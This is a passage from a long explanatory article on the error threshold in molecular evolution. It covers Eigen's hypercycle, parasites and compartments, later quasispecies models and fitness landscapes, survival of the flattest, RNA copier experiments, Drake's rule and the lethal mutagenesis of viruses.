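Here k_i measures how strongly member i benefits from its helper, and φ is the outflow that keeps the total constant. For the members' shares to stay constant, k_i x_(i−1) must equal φ for every member of the ring. All the shares can be above zero even if the k values differ, because a member with a larger k needs less of its helper. Ordinary competition has no such balance because fast replicators don't depend on slow ones.

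The ring allows several short molecules to coexist, each still limited in length by the error threshold. Their combined information may be enough to code for a better copying enzyme. Once that enzyme lowers ε, the individual genes can grow.

In *The Hypercycle*, Eigen and Schuster also proposed how the ring could have begun. Its first members could have been mutants within a single quasispecies, already present together and similar enough to respond to the same enzyme. The ring could then have gained members much as genomes gain genes today, by duplicating a gene and letting the two copies specialise.

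Growth in a hypercycle is unusually fast, because more molecules also means more help for each molecule. If all the members increase together, the total x follows roughly dx/dt = bx², where b is a constant, as long as material is plentiful. The solution is

x(t) = x(0) / (1 − b x(0) t)

which would become infinite after a finite time if supplies never ran out. Eigen valued this kind of growth because it makes selection very sharp. It also favours whichever hypercycle becomes common first. Suppose a new one is twice as efficient but has only a thousandth as many molecules. Its growth per molecule is then one five-hundredth of the established ring's, and it will die out. This could explain why all known life shares nearly the same genetic code. It also means that the first hypercycle to succeed could block a better one indefinitely.

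### Parasites and compartments

The biologist John Maynard Smith raised a serious objection in 1979. Suppose a mutant of the third RNA responds better to the second enzyme but no longer codes for a working enzyme of its own. Its growth depends on the help it receives, and the help it fails to give would have gone to the fourth RNA. If k_p is the mutant's value of k, the ratio of the mutant to the original third RNA grows at the rate

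(k_p − k_3) x_2

This is positive however small the mutant's advantage is. The parasite replaces the third RNA, the fourth loses its helper, and the ring collapses. A mutation that makes a member help the next one more gives it no immediate advantage over its neighbours, so selection does not favour it. Even without a parasite, if the second enzyme begins to help the fifth RNA as well, a shorter ring can form that leaves out the third and fourth RNAs and the information they carry.

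The usual reply is to put the molecules into compartments, such as droplets or simple membranes. An enzyme in open solution helps any suitable molecule it meets, including damaged and parasitic ones, but inside a compartment it helps only the genes enclosed with it. A compartment full of parasites grows slowly and leaves few descendants, while one with a good set of genes grows and divides. Selection between compartments can then oppose selection among the molecules inside them.

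But once there are compartments, the ring may be unnecessary. Any set of genes whose products help the whole compartment grow can benefit, whether or not each gene specifically helps the next. Mutations can also damage a ring in more ways than a loose collection of genes, because each member of the ring has to respond to one particular helper and help one particular successor.

When a compartment divides, its molecules may fall into the two halves at random, which can leave a half without one of the genes. With three genes and five copies of each, a given half has about a 9 percent chance of lacking at least one gene. With ten genes, the chance is 27 percent. More copies make such losses rarer but weaken selection, since one parasite among hundreds of good molecules barely slows the compartment, and the parasite's descendants have time to multiply.

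Compartments do not lower ε either. If a compartment carries one copy of each gene and needs all of them intact, L is the combined length of the genes. At ε = 0.01, three genes of 100 nucleotides each would require intact compartments to reproduce more than 20 times as fast as damaged ones, as would a single gene of 300 nucleotides. Extra copies relax this requirement, but only within limits. Computer simulations that combined mutation, random division and the accidental death of compartments at plausible rates suggested that early compartments could hold no more than three different genes.

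## When the threshold exists and when it does not: models since 1982

From 1982 on, theorists dropped the simplifying assumptions behind Eigen's formula one at a time. Allowing for finite populations and for back mutations, which turn a mutant into the master again, changed the threshold only moderately. The assumption that all competitors are equal matters much more, because without it the threshold can move, become gradual or disappear.

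A fitness landscape assigns a reproduction rate to every possible sequence. Theorists call Eigen's landscape a single peak because one sequence reproduces faster than all the others, which share a single lower rate.

### The single peak with every mutant included

In 1982, Swetina and Schuster calculated the complete quasispecies for a single peak. A binary message of 20 symbols has about a million possible versions, but all versions with the same number of errors reproduce at the same rate and behave alike. Grouping them reduces a million equations to 21, one for each number of errors from 0 to 20.

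Vishnoi (2013), in *Making Evolution Rigorous*, reproduced a later plot by Eigen for 20-bit messages, in which the population changes abruptly at an error rate of about 0.11. Eigen's simple formula puts the threshold at 0.109 if the master reproduces ten times as fast as its competitors. With that advantage, the master makes up 29 percent of the population at an error rate of 0.05, and the average sequence has 1.3 errors. At 0.10, the master's share is only 3 percent, and the average sequence has 5.5 errors. At 0.12, the master's share is a few copies per million, and the average sequence has ten errors, as many as a random string would have on average.

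Just below the threshold, nearly all copies contain errors, but the population as a whole still preserves the master sequence. At an error rate of 0.10, each position is correct in about 72 percent of the sequences, so taking the majority at each position across enough sequences would recover the master. Above the threshold, the million versions are almost equally common, and taking the majority is practically no better than guessing at random.

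### In what sense the threshold is a phase transition

In 1986, Leuthäusser showed that Eigen's model is mathematically equivalent to a version of the Ising model from physics, which represents a magnet as a grid of atoms that each point up or down. Neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. At low temperatures most atoms align and the material is magnetic, but above a critical temperature random motion destroys the alignment.

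A binary sequence can be written as a row of atoms, pointing up for 1 and down for 0, with its copy as the next row. A line of descent over many generations then fills a grid. Each atom tends to match the one above it, because copying usually succeeds. The odds of a match are q to 1 − q, or 999 to 1 at an error rate of 0.001. A higher error rate weakens this tendency, just as a higher temperature would. Selection appears as forces within each row that favour some patterns over others. The last row corresponds to the present population, so the behaviour of the grid's interior is not enough to understand the threshold, as *An exactly solved model of biological evolution* explains.

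A magnet has a true phase transition only if it contains infinitely many atoms. According to *Finite-size scaling of the quasispecies model*, physicists agree that sequences likewise have a true transition only as their length goes to infinity, and they have no accepted definition of the threshold for sequences of finite length. They have also disagreed about whether the transition is continuous, like the gradual loss of magnetism in a heated magnet, or abrupt, like the melting of ice. Herrera-Martí (2024), in *Error Thresholds in Presence of Epistatic Interactions*, treats it as continuous. *Error threshold in simple landscapes* classifies it as abrupt and attributes the disagreement to researchers looking at different quantities.

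A calculation for the single peak supports that explanation. Copying adds errors to the population, and selection removes them because the intact master leaves more offspring. The two processes balance when the average number of errors per sequence is

LεW / (W − 1 + 2ε)

where W is the population's mean reproduction rate divided by that of a damaged sequence. For 1,000 bits and σ = 10, the threshold lies at an error rate of 0.0023. At 0.0020 the master's share is 4 percent, but the average sequence has fewer than eight errors. At 0.0022 the share is 1 percent and the average is 22 errors. At 0.0025 the master has practically disappeared, and the average sequence has 500 errors, which is what random strings would have.

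The master's share, the quantity Herrera-Martí used, therefore falls smoothly to zero. The share of correct symbols stays above 97 percent almost to the threshold and then drops to 50 percent. *Dynamic Fitness Landscapes in Molecular Evolution* describes a closely related measure, the average similarity to the master, as the one physicists generally use. In a single line of copies, the share of correct symbols declines gently from the start, whereas selection on a single peak keeps nearly all of them correct until selection fails altogether.

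### Finite populations

Nowak and Schuster showed in 1989 that a finite population loses its master sequence at a somewhat lower error rate than an infinite one. Near the threshold only a few intact copies remain, so chance can remove the last of them. The shift in the threshold is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the population size, so a population 100 times larger has a shift ten times smaller. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) describes the position of the threshold as only weakly dependent on population size.

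Without back mutations, every finite population eventually loses its master sequence, because at some point all the intact copies will fail in the same generation. But Musso and Feverati (2011), in *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, note that the expected time until this loss grows by several orders of magnitude once the error rate falls below the threshold.

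Cerf (2015), in *Critical population and error threshold on the sharp peak landscape*, proved that there is also a critical population size. In his model, each generation has N members, whose parents come from the previous generation by a random draw that favours faster reproducers. For very long messages, a quasispecies exists in the long run only if

Nψ > L ln κ

Here κ is the number of letters in the alphabet, and ψ measures how hard it is for chance to remove the master. ψ depends on σ and on the average number of errors per copy, and falls to zero at Eigen's threshold. The condition compares two waiting times. A population that has lost the master needs on the order of κ^L generations to find it again by chance, while a population that has the master keeps it for about e^(Nψ) generations. If the second time is longer than the first, the master is present most of the time.

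The critical population size is therefore proportional to the length of the message. With σ = 10 and four letters, Cerf's formulas imply that a message of 1,000 nucleotides needs a little over 4,000 molecules if copies contain one error on average, and more than 100,000 if they contain two. These numbers matter less for a population that already has the master. At one error per copy, a population of 1,000 molecules would keep the master for more than 10^100 generations, and it fails Cerf's criterion only because finding the master again would take even longer.

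Crosato, Spinney and Morris (2025), in *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model*, found that too few errors can also destabilise a finite population. If one variant becomes common by chance, it produces more copies of itself and may take over. Frequent errors would soon restore the mixture, but when copying is very accurate, one variant can make up the whole population for a long time before another replaces it. They call this a fidelity catastrophe. It can occur below a certain population size, which grows in proportion to the number of possible variants. Since that number is enormous for any long message, they concluded that a realistic population may be unable to avoid both the fidelity catastrophe and the error catastrophe.

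They tested this with simulations of four-bit messages, which have only 16 variants. About 1,600 sequences with an error rate of 0.003 stayed close to the mixture that Eigen's equations predict. In a population of 100 with an error rate of 0.00016, different variants dominated at different times. But the simulation set the master's advantage at ten times the error rate, so the master in the smaller population reproduced only 0.16 percent faster than the others. Chance easily outweighs such a small advantage among 100 sequences. The switching is probably due more to weak selection than to accurate copying, and Crosato and colleagues acknowledge that a master with a large advantage might take extremely long to be displaced. The damage also differs from that of an error catastrophe, because the population still copies accurately, though the message it copies may not be the master.

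### When each error costs the same factor

Wilke objected that most work on the threshold had studied only the single peak, and that people then treated the results as general predictions. He cited a series of papers, including Wiehe's 1997 comparison of fitness functions, to argue that the landscape determines whether there is a threshold and where it lies. The single peak is a strange assumption for most messages, since a text with one wrong word is usually more useful than a random string of letters.

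A model with only two genotypes shows why the assumption matters. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, gave the better genotype w₁ offspring, of which a fraction μ₁ mutate into the worse genotype. The worse one has w₂ offspring, of which a fraction μ₂ mutate and die. The better genotype persists if

w₁(1 − μ₁) > w₂(1 − μ₂)

A faster reproducer can therefore lose, but only if errors ruin a larger share of its offspring than of its competitor's. Suppose w₁ is 3, w₂ is 2, and the faster genotype always loses twice as large a share. At losses of 20 and 10 percent, it leaves 2.4 good offspring and the slower one leaves 1.8. The threshold is at 50 and 25 percent, where both leave 1.5. At 60 and 30 percent, the slower genotype wins by 1.4 to 1.2.

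This difference in losses is largest on Eigen's single peak. A damaged sequence that suffers another error remains among the competitors and reproduces as fast as before, so the competitors as a group lose practically nothing. The master loses every copy with an error in any of its L symbols. A longer message therefore increases the master's losses but not its competitors'.

Now suppose instead that each error reduces the reproduction rate by the same factor, 1 − s. A sequence with one error still has L − 1 correct symbols to lose, and it leaves fewer good copies whenever it loses one. Leaving aside lucky repairs, the master outperforms it if

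q^L > (1 − s) q^(L−1)

which simplifies to q > 1 − s, or ε < s. The length has dropped out. Selection acts on each position almost separately, much as in the rule of Eigen's dice game that keeps every correct throw, and the share of correct symbols settles near 1 − ε/s.

The table below compares the two landscapes for binary messages of 1,000 symbols, with lucky repairs included. σ is 10 on the single peak, and each error slows reproduction by 1 percent on the other landscape.

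| Error rate ε | Master's share, single peak | Symbols correct, single peak | Symbols correct, 1 percent per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 30% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.0020 | 4% | 99.2% | 84% |
| 0.0022 | 1% | 97.8% | 83% |
| 0.0025 | practically 0 | 50% | 81% |
| 0.0050 | practically 0 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.0100 | practically 0 | 50% | 62% |

The last column declines gradually, and it would look the same for 100 symbols or 10,000. But at an error rate of 0.001, the expected share of the completely intact message on this landscape is about one in 10^41, so no real population would contain it. A finite population also keeps losing its best remaining versions by chance, which biologists call Muller's ratchet. A landscape of this kind can preserve most of the content at error rates that would destroy everything on a single peak, but it is much worse at preserving every symbol of one particular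 message, because selection barely acts against a single error.

Length also drops out of the condition only if each error lowers the reproduction rate by the same percentage however long the message is. If that reduction is 1 percent, a perfect message of 1,000 bits reproduces about 150 times as fast as a random one, and a perfect message of 2,000 bits about 23,000 times as fast. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, considered such growth hardly realistic. If the total advantage stays fixed at 150-fold, doubling the length halves the effect of each error, so the error rate must also halve to keep the same share of symbols in the population correct. The inverse relation between length and error rate returns, though still without a sharp threshold.

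### How the threshold depends on length

Semenov, Bratus and Novozhilov (2014), in *On the behavior of the leading eigenvalue of Eigen's evolutionary matrices*, proposed an estimate of the critical error rate for any landscape. For small error rates it comes to

ε* ≈ ln(w_max / w_mean) / L

where w_max is the highest reproduction rate and w_mean is the average over all possible sequences. They conjectured the formula after proving a version of it for the single peak, and it agreed well with their numerical calculations for several other landscapes. On a single peak, w_mean is practically the competitors' rate, so the formula reduces to Eigen's. If each error costs the same factor, w_max / w_mean grows exponentially with length. L then cancels, and the estimate is about s/2 for messages of any length. In the table's last column that would be an error rate of 0.005, where nothing abrupt happens,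 so the formula can indicate a scale even when there is no threshold.

Semenov and colleagues concluded that the critical error rate is not, in general, inversely proportional to length. They also showed that Eigen's formula underestimates the error rate a population can tolerate, sometimes badly, if it is applied to an uneven landscape by treating all competitors as equal to the second-best sequence. This happens because most competitors are much worse than the second best.

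There is no complete rule for telling which landscapes have a threshold. *Generalized Quasispecies Model on Finite Metric Spaces* (2017) lists necessary and sufficient conditions among the things still missing from the theory. Vishnoi proved that a threshold exists for one class of landscapes, in which at most k sequences reproduce faster than the rest, none of them more than c times as fast, and all the others reproduce at the same rate. He defined the threshold as the lowest error rate at which the population comes within a small distance δ of a uniform distribution. Up to constant factors, it lies between

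ln(c/δ) / L and ln(ckL/δ) / L

The landscape may have several peaks of different heights, as long as they all rise from a flat plain. The threshold stays near 1/L if k is modest, but the upper limit becomes uninformative if the number of good sequences itself grows exponentially with length. Vishnoi justified the flat plain partly by noting that researchers usually estimate the fitness of a limited number of sequences and assign the same value to the rest. This is a sensible way to save work, but it isn't evidence that real landscapes are flat.

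A rugged landscape is another alternative to the single peak, besides a gradual decline. It has several peaks separated by valleys, and the effect of one mutation depends on others. Herrera-Martí simulated such landscapes and found a transition from high to low average fitness in them too, although the share of any single master was no longer a useful measure because the population could settle on different peaks.

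### Lethal and neutral mutations

Wilke also argued against the threshold in nature on the basis of lethal mutations. On a single-peak landscape, damaged sequences displace the master by outnumbering it, but mutants that cannot reproduce do not compete with it. If every error were lethal and the population size stayed constant, all the survivors would be perfect copies at any error rate. Wilke cited a 1993 proof by Wagner and Krall and concluded that a landscape with lethal mutants has no error threshold, and that the concept therefore has little relevance to viruses.

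Takeuchi and Hogeweg replied that the proof covered only genotypes arranged in a chain, where each can mutate only into its neighbour. In such a chain, another harmful mutation always makes a mutant worse. Real sequences have many positions, so a single copying can repair one error while making another elsewhere. The copy then has as many errors as its parent and may reproduce just as well. Mutants can therefore survive miscopying in a way the master cannot, which creates the difference in losses that a threshold requires.

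They tested the argument on a landscape where each error reduces fitness by 1 percent. Without lethal mutants, the population spread out smoothly as the error rate rose. When they made a random 95 percent of the mutants lethal, the master sequence's share of the population fell sharply at a critical error rate. For longer sequences, the fall was sharper and the critical rate was lower. Lethal mutations can therefore create a threshold on a landscape that otherwise has none.

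For a single peak, a short calculation shows how far lethal mutations relax the limit. Suppose a fraction v of the possible sequences can live, scattered at random. A competitor's copy survives if it is error-free or if its errors happen to produce another viable sequence, which has a total probability of Q + v(1 − Q). The master persists if σQ exceeds this, so the maximum length becomes

L_max = ln((σ − 1 + v) / v) / ε

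With σ = 10 and ε = 0.001, this gives about 2,300 symbols if all mutants are viable, 3,800 if 80 percent are lethal and 6,800 if 99 percent are. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* also reports that lethality lets a population withstand more mutation, because it weakens the mutants as competitors. Wilke was right that lethal mutants protect the master, but the limit disappears only if v is zero, meaning that all mutants are lethal.

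The calculation assumes that the population stays the same size however many copies die. If nothing replaces the dead, the population may shrink and disappear before an error catastrophe occurs. Bull and colleagues distinguish this extinction from an error catastrophe. An error catastrophe depends on which genotype leaves more surviving offspring, whereas extinction depends on whether any genotype leaves at least one.

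Neutral mutations relax the limit in a simpler way. If a fraction λ of copying errors make no difference to reproduction, the harmful error rate is only (1 − λ)ε, and Eigen's formula becomes

L_max = ln σ / ((1 − λ)ε)

for a sequence of L nucleotides. If half of all errors are harmless, the sequence can be twice as long, and measurements in catalytic RNA suggest that the harmless share can be substantial. The master is then no longer one exact sequence, but a group of sequences that do the same job equally well.

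### Survival of the flattest

Sequences also differ in how many of their mutations are harmless, and selection can act on that difference. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, compare two sequences that reproduce equally fast and miscopy half their offspring. In the first, one in ten mutations is harmless and the rest are lethal, so 55 percent of its offspring survive. In the second, one in five is harmless, so 60 percent survive and its descendants multiply about 9 percent faster than the first's. If almost every offspring carried a mutation, the second sequence's descendants would multiply about twice as fast as the first's.

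A robust sequence can win even if it reproduces more slowly. Suppose strain A reproduces 10 percent faster than strain B, but each mutation has a 40 percent chance of killing A and only a 20 percent chance of killing B. With an average of μ mutations per copy, A's growth is proportional to 1.1e^(−0.4μ) and B's to e^(−0.2μ). A wins if μ is below 0.48, and B wins above that. On a fitness landscape, A occupies a high, narrow peak and B a lower but flatter one, so biologists call the effect survival of the flattest. It is a threshold of the kind that Bull and colleagues described, except that the winners are still well-adapted sequences and not a random mixture.

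In 2001, Wilke, Adami and three colleagues demonstrated the effect with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for limited resources. They took 40 evolved strains and let each evolve for another 1,000 generations in two environments that differed only in mutation rate. Programs in the low-mutation environment usually came to copy themselves faster than their relatives in the high-mutation one. The researchers then chose the 12 pairs that differed most in speed and let the members of each pair compete at various mutation rates.

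Without mutations, the faster program in each pair copied itself at least 1.5 times as fast as its rival, and in two pairs more than ten times as fast. In all 12 pairs, it won at low mutation rates but lost and died out at high ones. In one pair that Wilke and Adami plotted, the slower program began to win at a mutation rate of about 1.25. Each strain's average fitness, measured separately at different mutation rates, was enough to predict where the outcome would change.

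These results also held in small populations. Wilke describes later experiments by Comas and colleagues with digital organisms of 54 to 272 instructions. The more robust strain consistently won at high mutation rates in populations of only 250, although at least 10^47 programs were possible.

Even when the researchers fixed the programs' length, programs under high mutation rates became more tolerant of errors, usually by giving up speed. Wilke and Adami suggest that they did this by re-encoding their information, sometimes with more redundancy and sometimes by losing highly optimised functions. If they are right, selection under frequent errors can favour a message that does less but tolerates more errors.

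### Selected information

Some objections to Eigen's formula concern how sharp the threshold is, and others concern how it depends on length. An older result sets a limit that does not require a sharp threshold. In 1966, the geneticists Kimura and Maruyama calculated that the average reproduction rate of a population in balance is Q times that of its fastest member. Wilke and Adami explain that this holds on any landscape, provided the fastest member has no neutral positions.

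Since Q is about e^(−Lε), the best version must reproduce e^(Lε) times as fast as the average. That is 7.4 times at two errors per copy and about 150 times at five. Anything that limits this ratio, such as a shortage of material or the time that copying takes, also limits L at any given error rate. L counts only the symbols that affect reproduction. A sequence can carry any number of other symbols, but nothing will preserve them.

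Musso and Feverati tested this distinction with Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Populations of 300 machines evolved for 50,000 generations, and each machine's score depended on how well its output matched the binary digits of pi. In every generation the machines were paired at random. The higher-scoring machine in each pair left two copies and the other left none, while in a tie each left one. The machines could grow by adding instructions, which stayed inactive until a mutation connected them to the working program.

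A rare best machine leaves twice as many copies as an average one, so Eigen's formula with σ = 2 predicts the most active code that selection can maintain. Each instruction has three entries that must be right, which gives a maximum of ln 2 / (3ε) active instructions. Across 3,740 runs, the best machines seldom exceeded this maximum. At higher error rates, populations that could grow quickly approached it early and then stopped improving.

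The best average scores came at an error rate of 0.00036, for which the formula allows about 630 active instructions. The best machines at that rate had an average of 334 active instructions out of roughly 114,000 in total. The inactive code was far longer than any threshold would allow for a working program, but it did no harm. The populations that accumulated the most inactive code also reached the highest scores, probably because it gave them more material to build on.

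## Tests in RNA molecules and viruses

In 1967, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let the RNA of the virus Qβ evolve without the virus. They put it in a test tube with nucleotides and the enzyme that copies it, let it multiply, and moved a small sample to a fresh tube with the same ingredients. After 74 such transfers, the RNA had lost all its genes but still had the site that the copying enzyme recognises, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. *Viruses and Evolution* reports that it shrank from 4,217 nucleotides to 218, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* reports that it shrank from 3,300 to 470. In both accounts, it lost at least 85 percent of its length. The shortened RNA multiplied 15 times as fast as the original, according to *Protein engineering*.

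Inside a bacterium, Qβ needs its genes to make new virus particles. In the test tube, Spiegelman supplied the copying enzyme, so the genes only made each copy take longer. Copying errors produced shortened molecules, and selection for fast copying spread them while preserving the part of the sequence that helped them copy quickly. This was not an error catastrophe, because the same enzyme maintains the whole genome in bacteria, where a virus without its genes leaves no offspring.

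When Spiegelman's group added a little ethidium bromide, which hinders copying, the RNA acquired three mutations within 25 transfers and became more resistant to it. Eigen later started with only nucleotides and the enzyme, without any RNA. Self-copying RNA still appeared and evolved into something similar to Spiegelman's short molecule. The final molecule apparently depended more on conditions in the tube than on the original RNA sequence.

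### Drake's rule

If copying accuracy limits length, organisms with long genomes should copy them more accurately. In 1991, the geneticist John Drake compared seven microbes with DNA genomes: four viruses that infect bacteria, one bacterium and two fungi. Their genome lengths varied by a factor of about 6,500 and their error rates per symbol by a factor of about 16,000. But the average number of errors per genome copy, Lε, was close to 0.0033 in all of them. Biologists call this pattern Drake's rule.

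RNA viruses make far more copying errors than DNA microbes. *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice* puts their rate at one error per 1,000 to 100,000 nucleotides. Drake and the virologist John Holland estimated in 1999 that several RNA viruses make roughly one error per genome copy, about 300 times the rate for DNA microbes. Coronaviruses have the longest RNA genomes, at about 30,000 nucleotides, and they also have an enzyme that proofreads.

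These findings fit a limit on length, but they also fit other explanations. At σ = 10, Eigen's formula allows some 700 times as many errors per copy as Drake found in DNA microbes, so the threshold is very unlikely to be what keeps their genomes short. Selection for accuracy could produce the same pattern without any threshold. How much errors harm a lineage depends on the number of harmful errors per genome, so a microbe with a longer genome gains more from a better copying enzyme. Once errors are rare enough, the benefit of further accuracy may not make up for the extra time and energy it takes. If different microbes reach that point at a similar number of errors per genome, Drake's rule follows. RNA viruses are much closer to Eigen's limit, but this doesn't show that the limit determined the length of their genomes.

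### How much damage a ribozyme can take

Kun, Santos and Szathmáry (2005), in *Real ribozymes suggest a relaxed error threshold*, used laboratory data to estimate the threshold for ribozymes, which are RNA molecules that act as catalysts. They chose two ribozymes that earlier researchers had mutated extensively. One, from the mould *Neurospora*, has 144 nucleotides, and they had activity measurements for 183 of its mutants. The other, the hairpin ribozyme, has 50 nucleotides, and they had data for 142 mutants.

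Kun and colleagues used these measurements to build a rule that assigns an activity to every possible sequence of the right length. A mutant that doesn't fold into a suitable shape has zero activity. Mismatched pairs reduce activity somewhat, and so do changes at sites where the identity of the nucleotide matters. The rule multiplies these effects. They then simulated populations of 10,000 molecules, using activity as a proxy for reproduction rate, and recorded how long the populations lasted at different error rates. They estimated the threshold by extrapolating to an infinite population.

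| Fitness landscape | Threshold ε, *Neurospora* ribozyme | Threshold ε, hairpin ribozyme |
|---|---|---|
| Single peak, all mutants equal | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| Individual mutations differ, folding ignored | 0.033–0.038 | 0.054–0.134 |
| Individual mutations and folding included | 0.053 | 0.144 |

The error threshold on the realistic landscape was more than three times that on the single peak. About a quarter of all single mutations did not affect activity, because many base pairs can change as long as the two nucleotides still pair.

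To extend this result to whole genomes, Kun and colleagues used the formula that allows for neutral mutations. From the simulated thresholds, they calculated a superiority of 318 for one ribozyme and 386 for the other. At ε = 0.001, these values give a maximum length of between 7,000 and 8,000 nucleotides. A genome of that length could hold more than 70 genes of 100 nucleotides each, perhaps enough for a simple organism made of RNA. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry later found in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (2014) that the share of harmless single mutations predicts the overall frequency of harmless mutants well. This makes the formula easier to apply, since nobody can test every combination of mutations.

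High superiority (σ) relaxes the limit more than harmless mutations do. Harmless mutations alone lengthen the maximum by 28 to 35 percent. At ε = 0.001, raising σ from 10 to 350 lifts the maximum from 2,300 to about 5,900 before counting any harmless mutations. But Kun and colleagues inferred that high σ from single ribozymes. If breaking one gene out of seventy only slowed an RNA organism down, σ could be much lower and the genome would have to be shorter.

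They also applied the formula to an RNA-copying ribozyme that another group had made, with an error rate of 0.03. They called this "an admitted leap". The formula gave a maximum length of about 250 nucleotides, enough for the ribozyme to maintain its own sequence if it could copy RNA that long. So their estimate would ease Eigen's paradox considerably, but the origin of an enzyme with an error rate of 0.001 would still need to be explained.

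### RNA that evolves with an RNA copier

Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024), in *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, studied a similar question in real molecules. They used two ribozymes that copy RNA, one more accurate than the other. The more accurate one came from 18 further rounds of laboratory evolution, in which each copier had to make a complicated ribozyme that a few mistakes would ruin. The resulting copier differed from the older one by ten mutations.

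The researchers gave both copiers the same RNA to copy, a hammerhead ribozyme, which cuts RNA. In each round the copier made a complementary strand from the hammerhead and then a new hammerhead from that strand. Each new hammerhead was attached to a magnetic bead by a piece of RNA that a working hammerhead could cut. The researchers collected the molecules that cut themselves free and used them in the next round. Protein enzymes multiplied these molecules between rounds, but the researchers checked separately and found that these steps did not noticeably favour any sequence.

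The ribozymes had to copy 27 nucleotides in both directions, and ten of these tolerate no change. The fidelities below are per nucleotide for a complete round of copying, and the values in the third and fourth rows are calculated from them using Eigen's arithmetic.

| | Less accurate copier | More accurate copier |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity q | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| Error rate ε | 0.186 | 0.109 |
| Chance that all ten critical nucleotides are right | 13% | 32% |
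| Superiority needed to maintain those ten | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Mutations by round 3 | five or more in over half the molecules | three on average |
| Diversity at round 8 (1 = every sequence different) | 0.97 | about 0.6 |
| Cutting activity at round 8 | barely detectable | maintained |

With the less accurate copier, the population drifted towards random sequences. New variants appeared, but none could stay common. With the more accurate one, the population stayed in clusters around working hammerheads, and a succession of better variants replaced the original.

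Selection preserved the successful line. Without it, eight rounds of accumulated errors would have left only about one molecule in 10,000 with all ten critical nucleotides. The failed line also went through selection every round, but copying destroyed good molecules faster than selection could replace them. This result closely matches the situation Eigen described and is much better evidence for it than a comparison of genome lengths.

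The position of the threshold is less certain. The experiment tested only two error rates, with one line for each copier, and the copiers worked at different magnesium concentrations, which affect both yield and accuracy. Selection was also imperfect, because some inactive molecules came off the beads when their RNA broke by itself, which reduced the advantage of working ones. This may be why the less accurate copier did worse than the estimate by Kun and colleagues would suggest. With a superiority of 350 and 22 percent of mutations harmless, it should have maintained about 37 nucleotides, but it lost a message of 27.

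In the successful population, too, variants replaced the original message. They were two to eight times easier to copy, depending on the variant and the strand, but their cutting activity was lower by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Overall, their fitness was three to eight times that of the original. As in Spiegelman's tubes, the molecules evolved towards what the procedure selected for, which this time was function as well as easy copying.

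Papastavrou and colleagues estimate that the copier could maintain its own sequence of 182 nucleotides at a fidelity of 0.97 to 0.98 under suitable selection. If all 182 nucleotides had to be correct, a fidelity of 0.975 would require a superiority of about 100, so the estimate depends on strong selection and on many mutations being harmless.

A shorter copier would need less accuracy. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (2026) introduced QT45, a copier only 45 nucleotides long that joins building blocks of three nucleotides at a time. It can also make a hammerhead ribozyme. According to *Brave new RNA world(s)*, QT45 makes its own complementary strand with a fidelity of 0.941 per nucleotide, so about 6 percent of full-length strands would be free of errors. When QT45 copied itself, the yield was only about 0.2 percent over 72 days. Its threshold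 remains untested because it has not yet sustained rounds of copying and selection. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, a review from September 2026, still cites a hammerhead experiment as the demonstration that an RNA copier can be accurate enough to maintain a function.

### Killing viruses with errors

If RNA viruses have mutation rates close to the threshold, a drug that makes them copy less accurately might push them over it. Crotty and colleagues tested this with ribavirin, an existing antiviral drug, in *The broad-spectrum antiviral ribonucleoside ribavirin is an RNA virus mutagen* (2000). Ribavirin resembles a nucleotide, and the copying enzyme of poliovirus sometimes builds it into new RNA, where it can pair with more than one kind of nucleotide. Infected cells still made nearly normal amounts of viral RNA but produced over 99 percent less infectious virus. The drug's antiviral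 effect rose with its mutagenic effect, and Crotty and colleagues concluded that it forces the virus into error catastrophe.

In 2001, researchers measured how well mutated viral RNA could still start an infection. *Pushing viruses over the error threshold*, on virology.ws, reports that about 30 percent of infectivity remained at two mutations per genome and almost none at seven.

This steep fall does not require a threshold. If every additional mutation lowers infectivity by the same factor, 30 percent at two mutations implies about 1.5 percent at seven. The same exponential decline occurs in a single line of copies. *Lethal Mutagenesis of Poliovirus Mediated by a Mutagenic Pyrimidine Analogue* reported the same kind of relationship with a different mutagen. The logarithm of the amount of virus fell linearly as more of the mutagen entered the RNA. Crotty and colleagues had also measured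 the damage after a single round of infection, whereas an error catastrophe takes many generations.

Better evidence that mutations harmed the virus comes from *A single mutation in poliovirus RNA-dependent RNA polymerase confers resistance*, which describes a poliovirus that became resistant to ribavirin because its copying enzyme made fewer errors. More accurate copying would be unlikely to protect the virus from a drug that worked in some other way. The more accurate virus was also less fit and less virulent in mice, at least under selective pressure, so fewer errors are not always better for a virus.

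### Error catastrophe or extinction

Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke offered a different explanation in *Theory of lethal mutagenesis for viruses* (2007). A virus will die out if every version of it leaves, on average, less than one offspring that infects a new cell. Bull and colleagues had already distinguished this kind of extinction from an error catastrophe.

In the simplest case, let R be the number of offspring that would infect new cells if there were no harmful mutations, and U the average number of harmful mutations per genome in each generation. A fraction e^(−U) of the offspring escapes new harmful mutations, so the population eventually dies out if

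R e^(−U) < 1, or U > ln R

This condition has the same form as Eigen's, with R in place of σ, but the superiority σ compares the master with its competitors, whereas R counts offspring and depends on the surroundings. A virus with R = 10 can withstand up to 2.3 harmful mutations per generation. If the immune system destroys four-fifths of its offspring, R falls to 2 and the limit to 0.7. A dose of mutagen that fails in a laboratory dish might therefore work in a patient, even though the virus makes the same number of errors in both. An error catastrophe could even help the virus survive, because the versions that take over tolerate mutations better.

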